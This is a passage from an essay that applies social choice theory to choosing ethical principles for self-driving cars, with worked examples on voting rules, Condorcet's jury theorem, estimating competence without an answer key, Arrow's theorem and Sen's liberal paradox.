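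Peter replies that discussion also changes what people want and which options they consider, while a coin toss only selects an outcome. This is a good reply to the idea of a society that replaced politics with coin tosses, but it works much less well against the Post-Deliberative Coin Flip, which keeps all the discussion. She could add that people would deliberate less carefully if they knew a coin would settle the matter. That seems likely, but it is a prediction about behaviour and doesn't explain why careful discussion matters. Peter does accept a weaker form of the objection, that proceduralists who talk only about fairness don't make clear what people gain from deliberating.

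Schwartzberg answers that "fairness" is the wrong word for what the coin offers. Random choice is attractive when people don't want reasons to influence a decision, but in political decisions they do. She thinks a fair democratic procedure has to be sensitive to reasons, so the coin fails. But this makes Estlund's point about better reasons relevant again. A procedure can respond to people's reasons without ranking them, as a meeting might by hearing every speaker, but then bad reasons influence the outcome as easily as good ones.

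A simpler reply is that a vote responds to voters. Suppose that after a full debate, 60 of 100 residents want slow cars and 40 want fast ones. A resident who persuaded ten neighbours to change sides may have changed the result if a vote decides, but she has made no difference to the odds if a coin does. The coin therefore doesn't give people the say that the procedural justification calls for. This reply doesn't depend on slow cars being right.

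Estlund makes this harder with a procedure he calls Queen for a Day, in which a random draw picks one citizen to decide. Everyone has an equal say in advance, and each new supporter raises an option's chances, so one can prefer majority voting only by looking at what happens afterwards. In the example, a majority vote always gives 60 people what they voted for. Queen for a Day satisfies 60 people with probability 0.6 and 40 people with probability 0.4, for an average of 52. The coin averages 50. Someone who prefers voting because 60 is more than 52 cares about results, although only about how many people get what they asked for.

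*Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016), a reply to the political theorist Russell Muirhead, argues that pure procedural theories of legitimacy fail, and that Peter's version can't answer the challenges to them. Destri's diagnosis in *Right or Wrong, It's Democracy* (2017) is less drastic. She separates two questions that the dispute tends to run together, whether there are conclusive reasons in favour of a decision and whether people ought to obey it. A resident can think the new speed limit is wrong and still think she should keep to it. Destri argues that any justification of the procedure needs a criterion independent of it, and that this is as true for proceduralists as for people who judge democracy by its results. The two sides differ in how they relate the procedure to the criterion. Voting could be replaced by a better tool if it is a tool for making good decisions, but not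 if equal voting is a necessary part of treating people as equals.

Estlund is right that bare fairness doesn't explain why anyone should vote, but he hasn't shown that voters must value correct results. They may value having a say, or satisfying more people instead of fewer. A defender of the poll can therefore keep the procedural justification, but she has to admit that it rests on a commitment to equality that she held before the poll and would keep whatever the result, even if the residents voted to exclude tenants from all later votes. That commitment is an ethical view fixed in advance, though it assumes much less than a full theory of how cars should drive.

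### Fifty-five voters and five winners

Suppose the engineer is now committed to giving people an equal say. She asks 55 people to rank five principles for the car:

- A: protect the passengers first
- B: never endanger a person who was not already in danger
- C: always obey traffic law
- D: minimise the total number of injuries
- E: protect the road users who are least able to protect themselves

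The principles are invented, but the numbers are a stock example in teaching about elections.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

Under plurality voting, the principle with the most first-place votes wins. A wins with 18, against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. The car will protect its passengers first, the principle that the other 37 people rank last.

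In a top-two runoff, everyone chooses between the two principles with the most first-place votes, A and B. B wins 37 to 18.

Successive elimination removes the principle with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next surviving choice on that ballot, and repeats. E drops out first, and four of its ballots go to B and two to C. D, still on 9, goes next, and all its ballots go to C. C then has 21, A has 18 and B has 16. When B drops out, all its ballots go to C, which beats A by 37 to 18.

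The Borda count gives four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on down to none for a last place. D wins with 136 points. E has 134, C has 107, B has 101 and A has 72.

Under pairwise majority, a principle wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head comparison. E beats A by 37 to 18, C by 36 to 19, B by 33 to 22 and D by 28 to 27.

So the same 55 ballots can select any of the five principles, depending on the rule. All five rules treat the voters alike, since nothing would change if two people swapped ballots, and none of them favours a principle because of its name. An engineer whose only standard is that everyone should count equally has no reason to prefer one rule over another. Schwartzberg's demand for stability might count against pairwise majority, which produced no winner for the commuter, the parent and the energy-saver, but it does produce one from these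 55 ballots.

The result depends on the list of principles as well as the voting rule. If the engineer had left out C, the traffic-law principle, the Borda count would have given E 98 points and D 93, so E would have won. D led only because more people ranked it above C than ranked E above C. One of Arrow's conditions for a good rule forbids this dependence, but adopting his conditions means judging rules by standards chosen beforehand.

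### Letting people choose the rule

The 55 people could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote, and voting on that rule would require another, without end. Perhaps it would help if people who started with a rule would at least choose that same rule when they voted.

Suppose each person cares about a rule only because of the principle it would give the car. The 18 people who rank the principles A, D, E, C, B will then rank the rules in the matching order: plurality, Borda count, pairwise majority, successive elimination, runoff. The other groups' rankings carry over in the same way, so the table keeps the same counts, with rules in place of principles. Plurality wins a plurality vote on the rules with 18 votes, the Borda count wins a Borda count with 136 points, and each of the other three also wins under its own method. Self-approval therefore can't show the residents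 which rule is right, because all five rules have it and each would give the car a different principle.

Semih Koray used a much stricter test in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000). People rank rules by their results, and a rule is self-selective if it chooses itself from every finite list of rules that includes it, whatever people's preferences are. With these same voters, the Borda count fails when the list contains only the Borda count and pairwise majority. A Borda count between two options is a majority vote, and pairwise majority wins 28 to 27 because 28 people prefer E to D. Plurality also fails, because it loses a plurality vote against the Borda count alone by 37 to 18.

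Koray proved that when there are at least three options, a rule that treats them alike and follows any unanimous preference is self-selective only if it is a dictatorship, which is what people hold votes to avoid. A dictatorship is self-selective because the dictator also chooses the rule. If one resident, Ruth, decides everything, she can choose "Ruth decides", which always gives her what she wants.

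*Choosing How to Choose* (Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, 2004) proposes a weaker test for rules that say how many votes a group needs to change the status quo. A rule is self-stable if no alternative could win enough votes under that rule to replace it. Suppose three people each have an even chance of favouring any future change, independently of one another. Under majority rule, each person gets her way unless both of the others disagree with her, so she gets it 75% of the time. If changes need all three votes, she always gets her way when she opposes a change but only a quarter of the time when she wants one, which averages 62.5%. All three would therefore vote to replace unanimity with majority rule, so unanimity is not self-stable, but majority rule is.

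Sometimes no single rule survives, because whichever one a group adopts, enough members want to change it. In a committee of five, for example, two members might want one vote to be enough for a change, one might want two votes, and two might want three, with each preferring a number closer to her favourite. If the number is three, three members would rather have two, and they have enough votes to get it. If it is two, the pair who want three can raise it again. If it is one, any member who wants a higher number can raise it alone. If it is four or five, everyone wants to lower it to three.

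Barberà and Jackson showed that for many societies no such rule is self-stable, but that a self-stable constitution always exists if it can have one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. The committee could require three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change that number. Only three members would want to lower it, so the requirement would stay at three.

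This helps explain why constitutions that are harder to amend than ordinary laws tend to last, but their survival isn't evidence that they are good. The three members who want the lower number don't think the arrangement is right, but they lack the fourth vote needed to change it.

Voting experts have tried choosing a voting rule themselves. Jean-François Laslier's *And the Loser Is… Plurality Voting* (2012) reports a ballot in which 22 participants at a 2010 workshop considered 18 rules for electing a mayor. They used approval voting, in which each person approves as many options as she likes and the option with the most approvals wins. Approval voting itself came first with 15 approvals, successive elimination came second with 10, and plurality received none.

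The complete rejection of plurality is fairly strong evidence about expert opinion, since each participant could have added it to her list without giving up anything else. Approval voting's victory is harder to interpret because it won under its own method, and a different method might have chosen something else. Even a unanimous vote would have shown only what the participants believed. Someone who disagreed could fairly ask for their reasons, which would have to be about what a voting rule ought to do.

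### Requiring everyone to agree

The economist James Buchanan proposed a test that seems to need neither a correct answer nor a rule for weighing one person against another. In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy* (1959), he suggested that an economist should present a proposed change as a hypothesis that it would make people better off, and test the hypothesis by whether they all consent. Each person judges by her own standard. If everyone agrees, the change is not imposed on anybody. If someone would lose by it, the others can compensate her until she accepts.

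Requiring everyone's agreement for each decision would take too long. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock instead require unanimity on the constitution, which sets the rules for later decisions. When people choose a constitution, they don't know which future votes they will win. Each person expects some harm from decisions that others make against her wishes. Raising the required number of votes reduces this harm, to zero when everyone must agree, but increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision. She should want the number that minimizes the total of the two.

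In a town of 100 people, for example, the expected cost of others' decisions might be 100 − *n* when *n* people must agree, and the cost of bargaining might be *n*²/120. The total is smallest at *n* = 60, where it is 40 + 30 = 70, compared with about 83 under unanimity. Townspeople who face these costs could all agree to require only 60 votes from then on. Later majority decisions would then rest on a rule that even the losers had accepted.

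The trouble with requiring unanimity is that it leaves things as they are whenever people disagree. Suppose cars now drive fast past a house, and 54 people want to slow them down. If one commuter objects, the cars keep driving fast. Had the cars been slow to begin with, the asthmatic resident could have kept them slow against everyone else's wishes. The same people using the same rule get a different result depending on where they started, and that starting point didn't need unanimous consent.

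The rule also rewards people for holding out. Suppose a change is worth £100 to each of 55 residents. Fifty-four sign, and the last one, who also wants the change, pretends not to. She can demand up to £5,400 for her signature before the others would do better by giving up. If several people expect this, each will try to sign last. Buchanan and Tullock counted this kind of bargaining among the costs of reaching decisions, and it is one reason they didn't recommend unanimity for everyday use.

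The 55 voters do not agree unanimously on any of the ten pairwise comparisons between their five principles. They come closest on D over C, with 43 votes to 12. Under a unanimity rule without side payments, the car would keep whichever principle the factory had installed. If that was A, the 18 people who like it could block every alternative, even though the other 37 rank it last.

The engineer can let the public rank the principles, but she still wrote the list, and she has to pick a rule or say what the car will do if people can't agree. This supports Baum's conclusion that social choice at most reduces what designers impose.

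## Theorems that assume a right answer

Advocates of polling who want to claim that it does more than give everyone a fair say can turn to mathematics. Condorcet proved in 1785 that a large crowd of mediocre judges can be almost certain to choose correctly. The proof is sound, and people who call crowds wise often have it in mind. But it takes each person's chance of being right as given, and in ethics people disagree about that chance.

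### From three voters to ten thousand

Condorcet's jury theorem, in its simplest form, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p*, called competence, of picking the correct option. It also assumes that people vote sincerely and independently, meaning that if you already know which option is correct, learning how one person voted tells you nothing about how another did. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

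For an odd number of voters *N*, a majority needs at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 of them. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, give the probability that the majority is right as a sum over every number of correct voters *i* from *m* to *N*:

P(majority right) = Σ [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

The fraction counts the ways to choose which *i* voters are right, and the rest is the probability of any one such pattern. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than one person alone. Larger groups gain much more:

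| Voters | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.51 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 10,001 | almost 1 | 0.98 | almost 0 |

This follows from the law of large numbers. When ten thousand people each have a 51% chance of being right, about 51% of them will be, and luck rarely moves the share by a whole percentage point. The same arithmetic explains the last column, where people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right and adding voters makes a wrong majority nearly certain.

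Theorists have relaxed most of the assumptions. Voters can differ in competence as long as the average is above one half and the differences are spread symmetrically around it, although Goodin and Estlund point out that this condition is stricter than it seems. If the average is 0.7, nobody can be below 0.4, because nobody can be above 1. With more than two options, each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any other, which is a stronger requirement than doing better than a random guess. In their example with four options, 30% of voters choose the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But 40% choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two, so the wrong option wins.

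Independence is harder to relax. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, reports several proofs that allow some correlation between votes, for instance because people discuss the same evidence. But strong correlation can limit accuracy however many people vote. Suppose a misleading leaflet reaches the whole town on one issue in five, lowering everyone's competence to 0.3 on those issues, and competence on the rest is 0.675. Average competence is still 0.6, but a large electorate will get the leaflet issues wrong, so it will be right 80% of the time whether it has a million voters or a billion.

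### One vote, two values of p

In the earlier example of the road past the asthmatic resident's house, "fast" is right by the welfare key and "slow" by the rights key. If 101 townspeople vote and each has a 60% chance of choosing "fast", the philosopher with the welfare key puts *p* at 0.6 and calculates that the majority will be right with probability 0.98. Her colleague with the rights key agrees about the theorem and about how people will vote, but puts *p* at 0.4 and gets 0.02.

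The proof doesn't depend on what makes the correct option correct. One could replace "correct" with "printed first on the ballot", and the proof would still show that if each person has a 60% chance of picking the option printed first, most of a large group will almost certainly pick it. The result is a reason to trust the crowd only if we also assume that the option people lean towards is the right one.

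Joshua Cohen made this premise explicit in his 1986 essay *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy*, by requiring the independent standard that Schwartzberg later dropped. The political scientist William Riker had argued that vote outcomes are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal a popular will. Cohen replied that a vote could be fallible evidence about something other than itself. He followed Rousseau, who wrote that a citizen who loses a vote learns that she was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau's claim assumes that there is a right answer about what the general will is.

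Cohen also stated his standard, a general will consisting of principles much like Rawls's principles of justice. Hawthorne, who works with versions of the jury theorem, also openly assumes that a public good exists before asking how majorities might find it. Neither defines the right answer as whatever the vote produces. But in Baum's terms, Cohen relies on a predetermined ethical view, and a voter who rejects Rawls's principles has no reason to value a crowd's skill at applying them.

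One of Cohen's conditions for using the theorem was that the public should recognise that the procedure can produce good outcomes. That requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which brings back the evidential circle. According to Schwartzberg, Cohen was already beginning to doubt when he wrote the essay that democracy is fundamentally about combining opinions on an independent standard.

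### Reading competence off the votes

Perhaps the engineer can know that people do better than chance without knowing the right answers. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, in their 2018 book on epistemic democracy, call doing better than chance a modest requirement. People who know nothing will vote at random, and any relevant information should raise their chance of being right above one half, so it is "hard to see how people, in general, would be worse than random".

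Estlund thinks it is quite easy to see how voters could do worse than chance, because prejudice can mislead them. A resident who knows nothing about asthma is as reliable as a coin. One who is sure that asthmatics exaggerate is less reliable than a coin whenever an asthmatic's health is at stake, and if her neighbours share her belief, asking more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Estlund's complaint in 1993, as Williams quotes it, was that nobody can publicly establish whether voters fall below the threshold "without independent access to the truth".

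Goodin and Estlund tried to make the problem smaller by running the theorem backwards. If 60 of 100 people say yes, there are two simple explanations:

- Yes is right, and each person had a 0.6 chance of being right.
- Yes is wrong, and each person had a 0.4 chance of being right.

Under either explanation, each person had a 0.6 chance of saying yes, so the probability of exactly 60 yes votes is the same, about 0.081. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of an explanation, and two explanations with equal likelihood get equal support from the data. A bigger poll wouldn't help, because the likelihoods would still be equal with 600,000 yes votes out of a million.

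The engineer has to break the tie with what she believed beforehand. Suppose she initially gives probability *q* to the townspeople being the 0.6 kind and 1 − *q* to their being the 0.4 kind, and thinks yes and no equally likely to be right. When 60 people say yes, the probability that yes is right is almost exactly *q*. If she was 70% confident in the voters, she is now 70% confident in their answer, and the poll has only determined which answer gets that confidence.

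Goodin and Estlund acknowledge that they frame the question without answering it, but they think the framing helps because the size of the majority fixes the two values to choose between. After a 70–30 vote, one must believe either that people are right 70% of the time on such a question or that they are right only 30% of the time. Someone who applies a principle of charity, presuming her fellow citizens more likely right than wrong, will find 30% hard to believe. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, the lower value is 49.9%, which isn't hard to believe. She can therefore trust landslides more than narrow wins, whereas in the ordinary version of the theorem a 51% majority of a large electorate is nearly as certain to be right as a 70% one.

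They also describe when to withhold charity. If 90% of voters take one side of a racially charged question and 90% of the electorate is white, people may have voted by race. About 98% of the votes in the US Senate went to the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, but it was hardly credible that senators were either 98% or 2% reliable on such matters. Goodin and Estlund attribute the result to the senators' reliance on the same source, President Johnson's fabrications.

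Williams objects, as he did about the referendum lies, that an observer can find signs of this kind without learning whether they changed the result. He also rejects the charitable assumption that laypeople are competent in politics, saying it is no more plausible than assuming they are competent in mechanical engineering. That is slightly unfair, since people know things about their own street that require no training. But people can know how loud a road is without knowing how much a commuter's minute is worth, and a landslide on that second kind of question can be badly misleading. For example, when men voted on whether women should vote, a charitable observer using Goodin and Estlund's method would have found a lopsided refusal more persuasive than a narrow one.

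### Building an answer key from agreement

Answers to a single question give statisticians very little information. When the same people answer many questions, the pattern of who agrees with whom provides much more, and several methods use it to estimate the people's competence and the right answers together.

In medicine, several clinicians may record different things about the same patient when nobody knows the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their method starts from a provisional set of answers, such as the majority's, and works out how often each observer departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

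Anthropologists have the same difficulty when they interview people about a culture they don't know. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) built a model for an ethnographer who knows neither the answers to her questions nor how much each informant knows. In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) developed the approach for yes-or-no questions and found that fairly small groups of respondents are enough to reconstruct the answer key accurately. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) contrast this approach with ordinary testing, where the examiner marks responses against a known key, and link it to what psychologists call the general Condorcet model.

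An invented case shows why agreement is informative. Ana, Ben and Carla each judge several hundred driving cases as acceptable or not. Their judgments are independent in the theorem's sense, and each person has their own competence *p*, the probability of judging a case correctly. A person's edge is 2*p* − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who flips a coin and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so twice their agreement rate, minus 1, equals the product of their edges.

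| Pair | Agreement | Product of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ana and Carla | 66% | 0.32 |
| Ben and Carla | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her edge is 0.8, so her competence is 0.9. The same method, which doesn't require anyone to mark the answers, gives a competence of 0.8 for Ben and 0.7 for Carla.

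But −0.8 squared is also 0.64. If Ana's edge is −0.8, her competence is 0.1, Ben's is 0.2, Carla's is 0.3, and every entry in the reconstructed key flips. This second solution fits the data as well as the first. To discard it, the researcher has to assume that people mostly do better than chance, or check a few cases whose answers she knows independently. The assumption is reasonable for clinicians, because they have trained on patients whose conditions later became clear. Anyone who applies the method to moral judgements is making the same assumption that the wise-crowd justification already needed.

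The method can also give the least accurate judges the highest scores, even when every judge does better than chance. Suppose ten residents judge 20 cases, and in 8 of them the pollution falls on a neighbouring village. Nine residents give the villagers no weight and call all 8 acceptable. The tenth counts the villagers and calls all 8 unacceptable. On the other 12 cases, all ten give the same correct answer. The best-fitting answer key matches the nine, so they score 100% and the tenth scores 60%. If the villagers do count, the tenth was right every time and the nine were right 60% of the time.

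The nine do better than a coin flip under both answer keys, so the usual assumption holds and the method still favors their answers. It treats those answers as independent. Nine people erring independently would be extremely unlikely to all make the same 8 mistakes, so under that assumption they are far more likely to be right. A shared upbringing would explain the pattern equally well, but the model doesn't allow for one. Bias and insight can't be told apart from the answers alone when all nine share them, and the one person who disagrees looks incompetent in either case.

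*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) reports that the anthropologists' model can assign people noticeably different competences when they are equally competent, so its rankings of individuals can be misleading. The paper proposes a test for this problem.

Shared bias is a smaller problem for Romney and colleagues than for an ethicist. An ethnographer who wants to know which foods a community considers unclean is asking what its members believe in common, so their agreement is close to being the answer. But an engineer who asks whether a car may pollute the next village wants to know more than her town's opinion, which may be biased against its neighbours.

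### Which mistakes call for which voting rule

The 55 voters' rankings of five principles for the car produced a different winner under each of five voting rules, and treating everyone equally gave the engineer no reason to prefer one rule. The idea behind the jury theorem might give her a reason. If the ballots are imperfect readings of a true ranking, she can look for the ranking that would make those ballots most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. The economist Peyton Young showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) that Condorcet had been attempting something like this.

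In the model that Young took from Condorcet, voters compare the options two at a time, and each comparison matches the true ranking with the same probability *p* above one half, independently of the others. The most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most comparisons. The 55 voters made 550 comparisons, and the most likely ranking is E, D, C, B, A, which agrees with 356 of them. E (protect the most vulnerable road users) was also the pairwise-majority winner. Swapping E and D gives a ranking that agrees with 355. If *p* is 0.6, the first ranking is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as the second.

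The engineer needs only one principle for the car, and the principle at the top of the most likely ranking may not be the one most likely to be best. To find the principle most likely to be best, she should add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put each principle first. Young showed that when *p* is only just above one half, this method favours the Borda winner, which here is D (minimise the total number of injuries). If she starts by treating all rankings as equally likely, the result for these ballots switches from D to E at about *p* = 0.525, between people's comparisons being right 52% and 53% of the time.

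A different theory of error leads to a third principle. Suppose each voter is more likely to rank the true best principle first than any other single principle, mistaken first choices are spread evenly among the others, and the rest of each ranking is noise. The best estimate is then the plurality winner, A (protect the passengers first), because it has the most first-place votes.

So statistics can justify a voting rule to someone who knows how people go wrong. A doctor combining test results may know how the tests go wrong, because laboratories have run them on patients whose diagnoses were certain. To know how people go wrong about principles for cars, the engineer would have to compare their rankings with the true one. She would also have to know that people don't tend toward the same mistake, since all of these models assume they don't. Schamberger adds that the Borda count and pairwise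 majority require more competence than a simple vote, because people have to rank all the options.

### What would make a moral answer right

All of these methods use the word "correct" without defining it for moral judgements. Philosophers have several accounts of what makes a moral judgement correct, and *p* means something different under each.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes or wants. If discrimination against women is wrong, it is wrong even in a society where everyone approves of it. Competence, *p*, is then the probability that a person's judgement matches those facts. The jury theorem matters most on this reading, because the crowd could discover moral facts, but *p* is also hardest to find out.

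Schamberger argues that on this reading the theorem's conditions don't generally hold. Moral facts should not change from year to year or from one country to the next, so if legislators everywhere were better than chance at identifying them and met the other conditions, democratic parliaments would mostly reach the same decisions. But some legalise same-sex marriage, euthanasia and certain drugs while others refuse, and majorities within a country keep changing their minds.

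A realist could answer that the right policy depends on circumstances. A devout country, for example, may be right to give churches more money than a secular one does. Schamberger accepts this but doubts that it explains much of the difference. He expects that if members of the British parliament and the US Congress exchanged seats for some years and settled permanently in each other's country, each group would change its new country's policies a great deal. This conjecture is believable, but it isn't evidence. He also acknowledges that his argument leaves open the possibility that legislators in some countries are competent. But it doesn't identify those countries, and someone deciding whether to trust her own town needs to know whether it is one of the competent ones.

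Schamberger argues that even if democracies converge as they mature, their convergence wouldn't prove them correct. His example is the recent spread of restrictions on immigration, which he presumes most political philosophers would reject. The general point is right, but the example works only for readers who already trust the philosophers over the voters, so it too relies on a panel's judgement to determine the right answer.

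Constructivists think moral truths are what suitable people would agree on under suitable conditions. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) reads Cohen's theory this way, taking political right to be roughly a consensus among ideal democratic agents. Competence, *p*, is then the probability that an actual voter agrees with the ideal agents. A real procedure can closely resemble the ideal but leave out something that matters, so it may not reach the same results. For example, a town meeting may be informed, patient and sincere but include nobody from the village downwind. Two constructivists who describe the ideal agents differently will also assign different values of *p* to the same voters.

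Relativists, whom Schamberger calls conventionalists, hold that a decision is correct if it follows from the community's prevailing values. Competence is then the ability to identify what those values support, which politicians with advisers and opinion polls may well have. But Schamberger doubts that legislators all vote on that basis. Some follow local norms, but others vote by conscience, by party or by their idea of the national interest, and the theorem requires them all to be trying to meet the same standard. Another problem with this reading is that if a community's values are against same-sex marriage, then banning it is correct there, and a critic can object only that people have misunderstood their own values.

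Some theorists tie correctness to the majority but allow for error. In the version that Schamberger takes from Nicholas Miller and from Christian List and Spiekermann, each voter tries to identify the option that is right from her own point of view, and the correct decision is the one that is right for the larger group. Suppose slow cars would be better for 60% of a large town's residents, and everyone has a 70% chance of recognising which speed is better for her. The slow option wins with 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the vote, because individual mistakes cancel out.

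It requires both groups to be about equally good at recognising their interests. The people who would gain from slow cars might recognise this only 60% of the time, while those who would gain from fast cars do so 90% of the time, perhaps because the carmaker advertises. Average competence then rises to 72%, but the slow option's share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%, so it loses. Even when the larger group gets what is better for it, the resident with asthma may be in the smaller one.

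Finally, "correct" could mean "what the majority votes for". The majority is then right with probability 1, however many people vote and even if they vote by tossing coins. Average competence is the winning side's share of the vote, such as 0.6 when the vote is 60 to 40, so it is above one half whenever there is a winner.

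## Welfare and fairness criteria fixed in advance

Economists and computer scientists compare voting rules by stating a criterion, such as the total welfare of everyone affected or a list of conditions for a fair rule, and then proving which rules do well on it. They mostly avoid the word "correct". They can do this without assuming that voters can detect a moral truth or estimating anyone's competence, but they still have to choose the criterion. Welfare economists were arguing about where it should come from long before anyone wanted to program self-driving cars.

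### Bergson, Arrow and Little

Abram Bergson wanted to separate facts from values in economic advice. In *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938), he proposed writing the values down as a function that ranks every possible state of a society. An economist could then work out which tax or tariff leads to the best achievable state, but couldn't derive the ranking from economics. Someone who cares most about the poor would write a different function from someone who cares only about total output. Bergson thought the economist should choose values that fit those prevailing in the community, but he left open how to identify those values when the community is divided.

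In his 1951 book, Arrow asked for a rule that would take each person's ranking of the possible states and return one ranking for the whole society. He called this rule a social welfare function. Economists also used that name for Bergson's function, which is a single ranking that somebody has already chosen. Arrow's rule instead produces rankings, and can produce a new one whenever people change their minds.

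In *Social Choice and Individual Values*, an article named after the book it criticised, Little (1952) objected that such a rule only produces a decision. Whether the decision is good is a value judgement that somebody still has to make. Suppose a town votes for a speed limit of 40 kilometres an hour. A resident who voted for 30 can accept that the town has decided on 40 and still think 30 would be better. If the rule's output were a judgement of what is best, accepting it would mean giving up her own view every time she lost.

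Arrow replied in the notes he added to the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963). He agreed that he was studying a process for making social decisions, and that its output was not any individual's judgement of welfare. But he thought such a process was a proper way to make sense of the idea of social welfare.

Arrow comes close to the definitional circle, in which "better" just means "chosen by the crowd". He avoids it by accepting only processes that meet conditions he states before anyone votes. Little's point then applies to those conditions, since somebody has to judge that they are good.

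### Conditions that no rule can meet

In plain words, Arrow required the following of a rule for ranking three or more options:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third. This is the independence condition.
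- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes society's preference regardless of what others want.

Arrow proved that no rule for a finite group of people meets all four. The commuter, the parent and the energy-saver, whose majority preferences ran in a circle, can show why. Suppose the commuter and the parent always get their way when they agree. Both prefer "slow near homes" to "slow everywhere", so the collective ranking must put them in that order. If the ranking puts "fast everywhere" above "slow everywhere", the commuter has won against both of the others. If it doesn't, then to be consistent it must put "slow near homes" above "fast everywhere", and the parent has won against both of the others.

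Either way, one person has beaten everyone else on a pair of options. By the independence condition, that person wins on this pair whenever people split the same way, and a further step in the proof shows that they win on every other pair too. The same argument shows that any group of two or more people that always gets its way contains a smaller group that also does. By the Pareto principle, everyone together is such a group, so repeating the argument eventually leaves one person who always gets their way, a dictator.

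According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists now study the trade-offs in finding a satisfactory procedure and no longer read the result as proof that collective decisions are hopeless. But making a trade-off requires someone to decide which condition matters least, and people can reasonably reject any of the conditions.

Accepting every possible set of rankings means accepting rankings based on cruelty or racial hatred, which a designer may want to exclude. The Pareto principle assumes that nothing can outweigh the agreement of the people whose rankings count, so if all living adults prefer cheap, dirty cars, the harm to their grandchildren's lungs cannot change the result. The independence condition discards information that some people consider essential. If the parent ranks ten options between two speeds and the commuter ranks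 none between them, the parent might care more about the choice, but the condition forbids using that information. Even the ban on dictators depends on a judgement about equality, and a person who thinks Ruth is much wiser than her neighbours would need a reason to accept it.

Buchanan thought it was a mistake to demand a consistent collective ranking, even though the demand looks purely logical. Levi (1982) explains in *Conflict and Social Agency* that Arrow assesses voting and markets by whether they maximise a "social preference", while Buchanan, as an individualist, denied that a society has preferences to maximise. Levi writes that one possible answer is to reject individualism and allow that groups are sometimes agents with ends of their own. The engineer needs to take a side in this dispute before she can treat the three residents' circular majority as a fault.

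### One book and two readers

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. In his example, two men have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the second man enjoy it. The second would most like the prude to read it, because he finds that funny, and his second choice is to read it himself.

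| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Second man reads it |
| Second man | Prude reads it | Second man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man decides whether he himself reads the book if the other doesn't. The prude would leave it closed, so "nobody" beats "prude". The second man would read it, so "second man" beats "nobody". But both men would rather have the prude read it than the second man, so "prude" beats "second man" by the Pareto principle, and every option loses to another.

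Respecting unanimous wishes and respecting private choices can each seem neutral until the two conflict. Settling the case requires deciding whether a man's wishes about what someone else reads should count. A utilitarian who counts every satisfaction would include them, while a defender of rights might ignore them. Sen thought liberty might depend less on the rule for social choice than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices.

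In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) apply Sen's idea to personal devices. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong may want her phone to block nude images, and following a poll of other users would override her on a matter that seems hers to decide. They also question whether an aggregation rule should always ignore who holds which view. A group ordering lunch may give priority to the person whose birthday it is, and a hospital may give a doctor's judgement special weight. They agree with Seth Baum that choosing an aggregation rule is itself a moral decision.

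### How much welfare a majority can lose

Suppose a town of 100 people chooses between two speed policies, and an observer can measure what each policy is worth to each person on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifty-one people value policy A at 0.51 and policy B at 0.49, so they only slightly prefer A. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A majority votes for A.

| Criterion | A | B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
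| Total welfare | 26.01 | 73.99 | B |
| Welfare of the worst-off person | 0 | 0.49 | B |
| Number of people who get their first choice | 51 | 49 | A |

The majority chose an option with only about a third of the other's total welfare (26.01 against 73.99). The number of first choices favors the majority's option, but that measure counts the same votes again.

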